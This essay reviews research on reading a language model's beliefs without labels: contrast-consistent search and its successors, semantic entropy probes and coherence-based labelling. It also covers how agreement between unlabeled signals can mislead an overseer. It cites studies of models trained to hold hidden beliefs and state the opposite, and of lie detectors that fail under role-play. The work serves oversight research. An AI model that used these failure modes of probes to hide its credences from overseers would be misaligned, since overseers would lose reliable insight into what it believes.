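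The second dataset, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the labels for toxicity at least as well as the labels for explicitness. The exception was the method that repeatedly feeds a model its own labels as worked examples. That method had been overconfident about politics in the earlier experiment, so a method that avoids one problem may still have another.

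The LIAR result may partly reflect missing information, since an eight-billion-parameter model may lack the facts needed to judge an obscure claim about a state budget, while a left-wing claim is easy to recognise. But the combined PCA probes matched accuracy better than they matched politics, so the activations held at least some information about the facts. Either way, an overseer who asked about accuracy would have received an answer about politics, with nothing in the output to warn her.

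### How many features behave like truth

Burns acknowledged in 2022 that CCS might find a "truth-like" feature other than truth itself. He hypothesised that a model would contain only a few such features, including one for whether a statement is actually true. If so, researchers could list the candidates and use a little extra information to choose between them. With eight candidates, for example, the answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough.

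In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained twenty probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. In UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered CCS's accuracy from 92% to 91%, and average accuracy fell only slightly over all twenty rounds. Combinations of the directions also often worked. Choosing which of the twenty to combine takes twenty yes-or-no decisions, which gives about a million possibilities. Roger concluded that identifying the direction of a model's beliefs could take more than a little extra information.

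Burns replied that perpendicular directions can still give the same answers. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Any one of the three numbers separates them perfectly, so three perpendicular directions all detect the same feature. Burns therefore thought the twenty probes might be twenty ways of separating the same two clusters. Large, well-separated clusters would also help explain why untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

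When Roger removed the direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a further sign that there was only one truth-like feature. But removing that direction can have the same effect when two separate numbers carry information about truth, because it leaves the true and false activations with the same average on both numbers. Settling the matter would require checking whether the twenty probes disagree about particular questions, which is the comparison Burns said he wanted to see.

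The experiments with Alice come closer to what Burns asked for. Alice's opinion was random, so it matched the review's sentiment only about half the time. The experiments therefore show that the same activations can support two probes that give different answers. Farquhar and colleagues also dispute that there are few such features. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions. Each set of beliefs would be roughly as consistent as the model's own. Stricter consistency rules might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of a sensible character the model is simulating.

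This argument is about what would be useful to a model, and the experiments support only part of it. Each put a single character in the prompt, so none shows how many characters' beliefs a model represents unprompted. There is also evidence that some representations of truth do not depend on context. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, in which models learned to make errors when "Bob" appeared, reports that both unsupervised and supervised probes on the middle layers transferred well from contexts where the model was truthful to contexts where it was not. A probe that had only found what the current character would say should have failed to transfer.

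More recent work suggests that role-played characters remain a problem for probes in general. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested eight existing probes for detecting falsehoods, and many failed, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. All the detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Both papers show that a probe can work in ordinary contexts and fail when a model's words and beliefs differ in an unfamiliar way, though neither tests CCS on hedged answers.

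Even a short list of candidates might not help the engineer. If it contained both "true" and "what most metallurgists believe", she could choose between them only by using a question that most metallurgists get wrong and whose right answer she knows.

### What this could mean for a hedged answer

None of the experiments above used hedged answers, so extending their results to hedging is an inference. A cautious tone alone could not satisfy the CCS loss, because the halves of a contrast pair share all the text before the final "Yes" or "No". To give the halves opposite values, a probe would have to combine the tone with the final word, as probes did with "Banana" and "Shed".

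This could easily happen if the hedge is in the prompt. Suppose the engineer includes the model's earlier answer, "It might survive, but I wouldn't rely on it", and then asks whether the alloy will survive. A probe that had learned to match answers to stated opinions, as the probes may have done with Alice, would favour "No" because it fits the earlier answer better. The engineer would only have measured the hedge again, but she would think she had an independent reading of the model's confidence.

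A probe could also detect which answer is safer to give. The cautious reply is "No" to "Will this alloy survive fifty years in seawater?" and "Yes" to "Should a diver inspect the hull every year?" A model that was heavily penalised for wrong answers in training might well represent this difference. If every question has exactly one cautious reply, a probe that detects it can reach a loss of zero. An output of 0.05 for the alloy surviving would then mean only that "No" is the safer answer.

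A simulated character's doubt is harder to separate from the model's own. Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, and this character may be more cautious than the model's own estimates justify. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.9 that the alloy will survive but represents the assistant as undecided. The assistant's 0.5 for survival and 0.5 for failure are as consistent as the model's 0.9 and 0.1. The confidence loss discourages outputs of 0.5, but if the assistant has firm views on most of the training questions, a probe that tracks those views will still have a low loss. For the alloy, the probe would output about 0.5, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the model is unsure.

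This reading would be wrong if the model had a credence separate from the character's. But if everything the model represents about the alloy belongs to one character or another, the assistant's doubt may be the best answer to what "the model" thinks. The experiments with Alice can't show which is the case, because their prompts supplied the character.

The engineer can check for some of these problems without labels. Farquhar and colleagues recommend altering prompts to see whether a probe's answers follow features other than knowledge. She could ask the alloy question after a cautious passage and then after a blunt one, or ask whether the alloy will fail instead of survive. If the probe's reading changes with the tone, either the probe responds to tone or the passage has changed the model's credence, and either way she should not use the reading to overrule the hedge. If the reading stays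 the same, she has ruled out only the features she varied. Canavan and colleagues warn that real datasets may contain salient features that people cannot detect.

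## Attempts to improve label-free probes

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find the wrong feature, its result can depend on the random starting weights, and its outputs have no meaningful scale. Researchers have mostly worked on the first two faults, which show up in accuracy tests. An overseer judging whether a model's hedge matches its confidence also needs the third fixed, because a probe can become more accurate and still give no reason to trust an answer scored 0.95 more than one scored 0.52.

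### Removing a distracting feature before training

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues change the activations that the probe receives but keep the CCS loss. Ordinary CCS subtracts means taken over the whole dataset. Cluster-norm first groups contrast pairs with similar activations. Within each group, it then subtracts the mean of each half of the pairs and divides by that half's standard deviation.

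The film reviews ending in "Banana" or "Shed" show why subtracting each group's mean can help. Ordinary subtraction doesn't remove the product of random word and label, because that product averages 0 over all the "positive" statements. But the product is 1 for every "positive" statement in the "Shed" group, so subtracting the mean of those statements reduces it to 0. The difference between true and false statements remains, because about half the "positive" statements in each group are true.

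The sorting must not depend on truth, or the subtraction would remove the truth signal too. Laurito and colleagues therefore sort the pairs by the average of each pair's two activations. One statement in every pair is true and the other is false, so their truth signals cancel in the average.

This protection can fail because both halves of a film-review pair contain the same review, so their average still carries the review's sentiment. If the groups separated good reviews from bad ones, every "positive" statement in the group of good reviews would be true, and subtracting that group's mean would erase what the probe should find. Laurito and colleagues list among their limitations the assumption that pair averages contain no information related to knowledge. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need more study.

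They tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open model, with 50 probes in each condition. The last three rows use a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions, with prompts like those in the "I have no comment" experiment.

| Test | Ordinary CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words after film reviews | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion of film reviews | 56% | 77% | 85% |
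| Claims, default prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Claims, "literal" prompt | 73% | 74% | 81% |
| Claims, "professor" prompt | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The method recovered much of the accuracy lost to the first two distractions, but accuracy depended on the prompt's wording as much as before. Laurito and colleagues accept that the method does not separate what a model knows from what a simulated character would know. They also report that only a few of Mistral's ordinary probes had followed Alice's opinion, so removing its influence may not fully explain the improvement on prompts that included it. Canavan and colleagues, who used a professor's opinion and other less artificial distractions, found that cluster normalisation did not change their conclusions.

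A probe trained this way still gets its outputs from the CCS loss, so they are no closer to being probabilities. Dividing by each group's standard deviation may also discard information about doubt. Suppose a model's truth numbers are ±2 for a group of settled facts and ±0.2 for a group of fifty-year forecasts. After the division, both are ±1. Laurito and colleagues used ordinary normalisation when testing their probes, so that the probes could handle questions outside the groups, but the probe in this example would already have been trained on data in which the forecasts looked as certain as the facts.

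### Solving for the direction without training

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, first asked why CCS needs its confidence loss. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with both parts of the CCS loss and with each part alone. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was 93% with both parts, 94% with only the confidence loss and 67% with only the consistency loss. On film reviews, the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. Accuracy without the confidence loss did not recover when they used other methods to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which is usually given as the reason the confidence loss is needed.

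They found that the confidence loss instead steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This helps because a direction with little variation can look consistent while carrying no information. If both halves of every pair lie close to zero along a direction, their positions always sum to nearly zero. However, the loss also favours salient features, whether or not they concern truth, so its "confidence" reflects how prominent a feature is in the data more than how sure the model is.

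Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a condition that compares consistency with variation directly. Let X⁺ be a matrix with one row for each "Yes" activation after mean subtraction, and let X⁻ hold the matching "No" activations. Let X contain the rows of both. The difference D = X⁺ − X⁻ grows along directions where the two halves of a pair move apart. The method looks for directions θ, of length 1, along which D varies more than X does:

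(DᵀD − XᵀX)θ = μθ

This is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Each solution θ is an eigenvector, and the number μ that goes with it is its eigenvalue. Multiplying out DᵀD and subtracting XᵀX cancels every term except those that combine an activation with its own partner, which leaves

μ = −2 Σ (θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻),

where the sum runs over all pairs. A pair contributes most when its halves lie far apart on opposite sides of zero:

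| Position of "Yes" half along θ | Position of "No" half | Contribution to μ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | −8 |

The third pair is perfectly consistent but adds almost nothing, as Schouten and Bloem wanted. They get the same directions, in reverse order, if they look for where the sum C = X⁺ + X⁻ varies least compared with X.

They also tried dividing the variation in C by the variation in X. However strong the feature is, this ratio is 0 when the halves are exact opposites, about 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are identical. However, if there are fewer training pairs than numbers in an activation, many directions can reach 0 by overfitting those pairs.

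The calculation has no random starting weights, so it removes the instability. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, thirty runs of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% accuracy. The eigenvector with the highest μ gave 82%, below the median CCS run's 86%, but without labels no one could have known which CCS runs were accurate. On datasets where CCS was already stable, the two methods matched almost exactly.

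### Counting the consistent features

The first eigenvector has the largest possible μ, and each later one has the largest μ among directions perpendicular to all the previous ones. This makes the eigenvalues useful for the dispute over Roger's twenty perpendicular probes, which Burns thought might all be detecting one feature.

In Burns's example, true statements have the activation (1, 1, 1) and false ones have (−1, −1, −1). The eigenvalues per pair are 6, 0 and 0, which correctly indicates one feature. If truth instead appears as ±2 in the first number of an activation and an unrelated feature appears as ±1 in the second, and both change sign between the halves of a pair, the eigenvalues per pair are 8 and 2. These indicate two features, with the stronger one first.

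On real data, Amazon reviews had one eigenvalue clearly above the rest. COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, had two, and SNLI's eigenvalues were more evenly spread. Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was less reliable, which suggests that the random starting weights determined which of several consistent features CCS found.

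The examples with the most extreme positions along COPA's first direction suggested that it separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For the statement that a host served dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second eigenvector picked the more plausible answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the thirty CCS runs (68%).

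An engineer could do the first part of this without labels by listing the consistent directions in her alloy questions, reading the most extreme pairs for each, and discarding any direction that was plainly about something else. But Schouten and Bloem still needed the known answers to confirm that the second direction was related to the right choice. Finding a single large eigenvalue would not show that the direction tracks only the truth. If the model represents both the truth and what most metallurgists believe, and these agree on nearly every training question, they will appear as one feature.

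An eigenvalue describes how a direction behaves over the whole dataset, not how confident the model is in one answer. For the alloy question alone, the engineer would get a position along the direction, such as 2.3. She could use such positions to rank questions, but not as probabilities. She also couldn't tell whether a positive position meant "true", because reversing the direction θ leaves its eigenvalue μ unchanged.

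### An index that counts doubt as contradiction

A researcher can also keep the CCS probe and test whether its outputs stay consistent when a statement is reversed. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) did this with pairs of opposed statements, one safe and one harmful, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". In some pairs the second statement negated the first, and in others it expressed the opposing view in different words. They completed each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No", so the probe gave four outputs per pair: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one.

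Agreeing with one statement should go with rejecting the other, so s⁺ should equal h⁻, and s⁻ should equal h⁺. The first of their two measures, polar consistency, is the average squared departure from this:

PC = ±½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²]

The sign is negative if the probe prefers the safe statement under one ending and the harmful statement under the other. The second measure, the contradiction index, rises when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

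CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

In their examples, the index is 0.77 when a probe gives "Yes" 0.85 for one statement and 0.88 for the other, and 0.20 when the outputs are 0.92 and 0.14.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" in the negated statements with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this replacement changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, whereas switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by 0.073. The probes therefore seem to have relied on the meaning of "not", since a probe that only detected an extra word could have detected "ttt" just as easily. But safe and harmful statements also differ in social acceptability, and a probe that tracked this would score well on both measures regardless of what the model believed.

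The contradiction index is a poor guide to hedges for a simpler reason. If a probe is perfectly coherent and gives p to one statement and 1 − p to the other, the index equals 2p(1 − p):

| Coherent reading | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The probe's outputs do not contradict each other in any of these rows, but the index rises as the probe's confidence falls. Among the larger models, the median index was 0.41 in layers that separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time. A probe that correctly assigned a probability of 0.5 would score worse than that. Polar consistency does not penalize low confidence, but it is 0 in every row, so it cannot distinguish doubt from certainty.

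Sadiekh and colleagues offer measures that can expose an unstable probe before anyone relies on it. They did not set out to build a better probe, and they caution that CCS scores are not probabilities in the classical sense. Their measures can't convert those scores into levels of confidence.

### Predicting how much the answers vary

Semantic entropy offers a different target, one that researchers can compute from the model's own answers. They ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread over the groups. If a share fₖ of the answers falls in group k, then

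semantic entropy = −Σ fₖ log fₖ.

As *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains, high entropy suggests that the model is confused or lacks knowledge, and grouping by meaning stops mere differences in wording from counting as doubt. Ten answers to the alloy question could give these values, using natural logarithms:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say it will survive | 0 |
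| Nine say it will survive, one that it will fail | 0.33 |
| Five say it will survive, five that it will fail | 0.69 |
| All say it could go either way | 0 |

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute. Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead trained a linear probe to predict from a single activation whether the semantic entropy of the answers would be high or low. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which draws on this work, reports that using the probe instead of sampling loses about 10% of the precision.

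The probe has a clearer scale than CCS. Its output is the probability that the model's answers to a question vary widely, which a researcher can check by sampling more answers, without knowing which are right. The researcher also knows from the start which end of the scale means high entropy. But because the output describes variation among answers, it isn't a credence. A reading of 0.8 means that the entropy of the model's answers is probably above the chosen threshold, not that the model gives its answer a probability of 0.2. Splitting entropy into high and low also removes some of the gradation that a hedge depends on.

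The last row of the table is the bigger problem. A model that has learned to always say "it could go either way" has an entropy of zero, just like a model that always says the alloy will survive. Training that made the model's answers uniform also lowered the entropy that the probe learns to predict. A low reading therefore means that the model will keep giving the same answer, whether that answer is a considered judgement, a firm misconception or the hedge the engineer wanted to check. She could force the model to choose between "survive" and "fail" before sampling. The entropy would then measure how firmly it chooses, though a trained preference for the cautious option could still make every choice the same.

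### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without a probe. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It then fine-tunes the model on the labels it has found. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) expresses the second requirement, mutual predictability, as

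Σ log₂ P(yₙ | all the other examples with their labels),

where yₙ is the label of example n. If the model gives each of three labels a probability of 0.9 after reading the other two examples, the score is about −0.46. If it gives each 0.5, the score is −3, so the search prefers the first set.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on checking mathematics solutions, on TruthfulQA and on judging the quality of chatbot answers. On several datasets, training on ICM's labels gave about the same accuracy as training on correct labels, according to a follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues. They also compared ICM with simpler methods. One was to feed the model its own labels repeatedly, which according to Canavan and colleagues produced labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. ICM's elaborate search may therefore not be the reason it works.

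Good labels are mutually predictable, but so are labels that follow any other rule the model can learn from examples, such as "true if the review ends in 'Shed'". The score also doesn't penalize the choice of rule. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to two labels both being true and 0.5 to both being false. Given either label, it can predict the other with certainty, so both labelings get the maximum score of 0, even though each has a joint probability of only 0.5.

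ICM likely has one advantage over CCS. Its labels are words whose meaning the model learned from text, which should help determine which side means "true". The CCS loss doesn't help with this.

ICM's labels are a problem for judging hedges because they can't express uncertainty. If the model's credence that the alloy will survive is 0.55, ICM must still label the claim true or false. The fine-tuned model can output probabilities, but every example it learned from was labelled this way. When Canavan and colleagues mixed political opinions with mathematics, the simpler relabelling method was overconfident about the opinions, and ICM's true-or-false labels give it no obvious protection against the same fault. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the engineer would be measuring the confidence of a different model from the one that hedged.

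### Probabilities from the likelihood of a claim

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, aim directly at calibrated confidence. They use the probabilities in a model's output, not its activations. Their method measures how likely the model is to produce a claim after the words "The following statement is factually true:" and how likely after the same words with "false". If these likelihoods are q₁ and q₀, the evidence for the claim is

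E = log q₁ − log q₀.

Clumsy or unusual wording makes a claim less likely after either introduction, so much of its effect cancels in the subtraction. Bayes' rule then turns the evidence into a probability:

p = σ(E + log[π/(1 − π)]),

where π is the share of claims in the set that are true.

Computing E requires no correctness labels, but calibration also requires π, the share of claims that are true, which depends on facts about the world. A claim with E = 0.5 has a 0.62 probability of being true if half the claims are true, but only 0.15 if one in ten is. Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% while still assuming in their formula that half were false. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.1 to 0.4. When they used the correct share, it fell to as little as 0.04.

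The engineer doesn't know what share of her alloy claims are true. She could add the negation of every claim, so that exactly half of the combined set is true. But if nine in ten of the original claims were true, the formula would still treat each of them as starting from even odds.

Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 short factual statements in eight languages, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. It had the lowest average calibration error of the methods they compared, at 0.115. Its average AUROC was 0.689, about the same as the 0.694 for a version of P(True). Its Brier score, the mean squared distance between the probabilities and the truth, was 0.2405, while answering 0.5 to every statement would score 0.25. Srey and colleagues attribute part of the low calibration error in Hindi and Thai to probabilities that cluster near 0.5. The overall Brier score suggests that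 this clustering occurred in other languages too.

One cause may be that the method divides the evidence E by the number of tokens in the claim, to keep long claims from getting extreme values just because of their length. If a ten-token claim has total evidence of 3, Bayes' rule with even prior odds gives a probability of 0.95. After the division, E is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57. The engineer's hedge would look like a habit at 0.95 and like real doubt at 0.57.

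Chat training also weakened the signal. The average AUROC fell from 0.736 on base models to 0.652 on instruction-tuned models prompted in chat format, while the calibration error improved from 0.140 to 0.088. The probabilities therefore looked more trustworthy on the chat models, which an overseer would most want to check, but they separated true claims from false ones less accurately.

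## Checking one unlabeled signal against another

An engineer without labels could still compare her probe with other signals. If a second probe gave the same reading for the alloy, or the model's sampled answers agreed with the first probe, she might take the agreement as evidence that both signals were right. Statisticians have studied when this inference works, because doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease but no perfect one.

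### How the check becomes circular

The engineer's reasoning would run as follows:

1. She doubts the model's hedge, so she consults the probe.
2. The probe can overrule the hedge only if its reading reflects the model's credence.
3. Nobody has a record of the model's credences, and the alloy forecast has no correctness label. She can therefore compare the reading only with the model's own outputs, with other probes, or with the rules of probability.
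4. She already doubts the model's outputs, another label-free probe needs checking as much as hers does, and many features other than belief obey the rules of probability.
5. Agreement therefore supports the probe only as far as she has a separate reason to trust whatever it agrees with.

Comparing the probe with the model's stated confidence is the least useful check. A probe that matched the stated confidence on every question would get a perfect score, but it would never show that the model is more confident than its hedged answer suggests. The engineer needs the probe for questions where it contradicts the stated confidence, and those disagreements lower its score.

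A hedged or firm answer can occur with a probe reading near 0.5 or near an extreme. Each combination has one explanation in which the probe reads the model's credence and at least one in which it doesn't:

| Model's answer | Probe's reading | If the probe reads the credence | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Near 0.5 | The model is unsure | The probe has picked up the hedge from the prompt, or its two outputs contradict each other |
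| Hedged | Near 0 or 1 | The hedge is a habit | The confidence loss pushed an undecided reading to an extreme |
| Firm | Near 0.5 | The answer overstates the model's confidence | The probe doesn't work on this topic |
| Firm | Near 0 or 1 | The model is confident | The answer and the probe both follow an opinion quoted in the prompt |

If an engineer trusts both the probe and the model's words when they match, and blames the words when they differ, no result can count against the probe. Both responses are natural, the second because she consulted the probe out of doubt about the words.

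### Two signals that agree on 82% of questions

Suppose the engineer replaces the model's words with a second signal. Signal A flags a question as "really unsure" when the probe's reading is close to 0.5, and signal B does so when the model's sampled answers vary widely. She applies both to 100 hedged answers:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 41 | 9 |
| A doesn't flag | 9 | 41 |

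The signals agree on 82 questions. She would expect this if the model were really unsure on half of all the questions and each signal were right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both signals would then flag 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41% of the questions, and the other three cells can be calculated the same way.

Now suppose both signals detect whether a question is about the future, which is true of half the questions and unrelated to the model's doubt. If each signal is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the same arithmetic gives the same table, even though neither signal measures doubt any better than a coin toss.

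More generally, let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of questions that the two signals get wrong, and e₁₂ the share that both get wrong. Then

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

Several very different situations give 82%:

| Situation | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both track doubt, with independent errors | 10% | 10% | 1% | 82% |
| A is perfect and B is fairly good | 0% | 18% | 0% | 82% |
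| Both track doubt but point the wrong way | 90% | 90% | 81% | 82% |
| Both track an unrelated feature | 50% | 50% | 41% | 82% |

The engineer can't calculate e₁₂ from the other quantities. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023), which criticises earlier work on agreement rates, points out that the correlation between two classifiers is a separate unknown from their error rates.

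If both signals flag the alloy question, her conclusion depends on what they track. If they track doubt with independent errors, the chance that the model is unsure is 0.405/0.41, or about 99%. If they track an unrelated feature, the chance is still 50%, as it was before she looked.

Disagreement between A and B is more informative than agreement. Whenever they differ, one of them is wrong, so 18 disagreements mean at least 18 errors between them. Their agreement on the other 82 questions doesn't rule out more errors, because both signals could be wrong on all of them.

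### Estimating error rates without a perfect test

A medical test has two error rates: the share of healthy people it wrongly marks as ill, and the share of ill people it misses. Two tests therefore have four error rates between them, and the share of people who have the disease is a fifth unknown. The results fill a table with four cells, but the cells must add up to the number of people, so they supply only three independent facts. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set out the same count for larger designs:

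| Design | Unknowns | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one group of people | 5 | 3 |
| Three tests, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one group | 9 | 15 |
| Two tests, two groups with different disease rates | 6 | 6 |

Three tests on one group are therefore enough if their errors are independent given each person's true state. That is, among ill people, a miss by one test makes a miss by another no more or less likely, and the same holds for false alarms among healthy people.

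Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a general procedure for such cases and tried it on five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The procedure starts with a guess about each patient, such as the raters' majority opinion, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guesses were correct. It then uses these error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

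For three signals, a simple case can be solved by hand. Assume that half the questions are doubtful and that each signal is equally accurate on doubtful and confident ones. Let v be twice a signal's accuracy minus 1, and c be twice the agreement between two signals minus 1. If errors are independent, c is the product of the two signals' v values, so

v_A² = c_AB × c_AC / c_BC.

Suppose a new signal C agrees with A on 74% of questions and with B on 74%, while A and B still agree on 82%. The three values of c are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64. This gives v_A² = 0.64, so v_A is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. B is also 90% accurate, and C is 80% accurate. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same product pattern for larger numbers of classifiers and proves that, under independence, the estimates approach the true accuracies as the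 data grow.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply them to two groups with different disease rates and each test's error rates are the same in both groups. They used results from two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. Without knowing who had tuberculosis, they estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by growing the bacteria had found rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

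Agreement between unlabeled signals can therefore be evidence, and computer scientists have applied the idea to classifiers. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts Hui and Walter's method to several classifiers and populations. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement with logical constraints, such as the rule that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes. On four real data sets, its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. A constraint of this kind would be weaker evidence for CCS, which is already trained to apply the rule to a statement and its negation, so a low rate of violations would partly reflect that training.

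Even when there are as many equations as unknowns, any set of error rates that fits the data has a counterpart that fits equally well, in which "ill" and "healthy" are swapped and every signal is read in reverse. Hui and Walter rule out the counterpart by assuming that the established test is better than chance, which is reasonable for a test that doctors already use. The CCS loss has the same ambiguity, but the engineer has no established probe to resolve it.

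### Why probes share their errors

Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors when tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may also be nearly independent when advisers did not communicate, or when algorithms use different design principles or separate sources of information. Two probes on the same model can have different designs, but they read the same activations.

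Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS with those from a principal component analysis (PCA) of the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair. Two independent methods that were each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In every case the researchers tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This fits Scott Emmons's calculation that PCA was roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the 2022 experiments.

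Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring the consistency that CCS looks for, but the two calculations have more in common than their purposes suggest. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the positions of the two halves along a direction, and both average zero, the variance of their difference is the average of

(z⁺)² + (z⁻)² − 2z⁺z⁻.

The first two terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, which is also how a probe lowers the confidence loss. The last term adds to the variance when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which the consistency loss also favours. PCA maximises variance, so it tends to find the same directions as CCS.

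Other label-free probes are also closely related, so an engineer who used all four methods would be running nearly the same probe four times. The eigenproblem of Schouten and Bloem performs about as well as CCS, and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that its alternative loss, at one setting, gives a probe with very similar weights.

Some of the extra agreement could come from the model's own false beliefs. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, two probes that read its beliefs perfectly will both classify that claim as true, which will look like a shared error when they are compared with the right answers. The engineer needs the probes' errors to be independent given the model's credence, not given the truth, and correctness labels can't test that. But the model's beliefs can't explain why PCA and many of the CCS probes sorted film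 reviews by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed".

Signals from outside the activations, such as token probabilities, stated confidence and the spread of sampled answers, would be a better choice because they come from different calculations. But they still come from one model. If training penalised wrong answers heavily, it could have made the model's words, sampled answers and internal state more cautious on the same questions. The engineer suspects this kind of error, which would affect all her signals at once.

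Errors can also coincide because some cases are harder than others. Walter and Irwig make this point about diseases that range from mild to severe, where every test is more accurate on clear cases than on borderline ones. Suppose three signals are always right on half the questions and, independently of one another, right 60% of the time on the borderline half. Each is 80% accurate overall, and each pair agrees on 76% of questions. The formula above would give an accuracy of 86%.

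Another difficulty with Hui and Walter's two-group design is that it requires the same error rates in both groups. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, report that CCS and similar methods do worse when true and false labels are unbalanced. If the engineer compared easy questions with hard ones, and "Yes" was the right answer more often in one set, the probe's error rates could differ between the sets.

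### When the best signal looks the worst

Shared errors usually make signals look more accurate than they are. They can also make a good signal look bad. Take the three signals that seemed to be 90%, 90% and 80% accurate. Suppose instead that C is always right, while A and B are each wrong on 26% of questions and both wrong on 17%. The signals would produce the same pattern of answers:

| Pattern | A 90%, B 90%, C 80% accurate, independent errors | C always right, A and B share errors |
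|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 65% | 65% |
| Only C differs | 17% | 17% |
| Only A differs | 9% | 9% |
| Only B differs | 9% | 9% |

If A and B were CCS and PCA, and C were a different kind of signal, the engineer would conclude that C was the weakest and might discard it even if it were the only one that worked.

Walter and Irwig found this ambiguity in real data. Three radiologists had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. If the radiologists' errors were independent, the second radiologist missed an estimated 36% of cases of thickened lung lining, and the other two missed about 24% and 25%. Walter and Irwig note that the second radiologist may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but that correlated errors by the other two could also explain the results.

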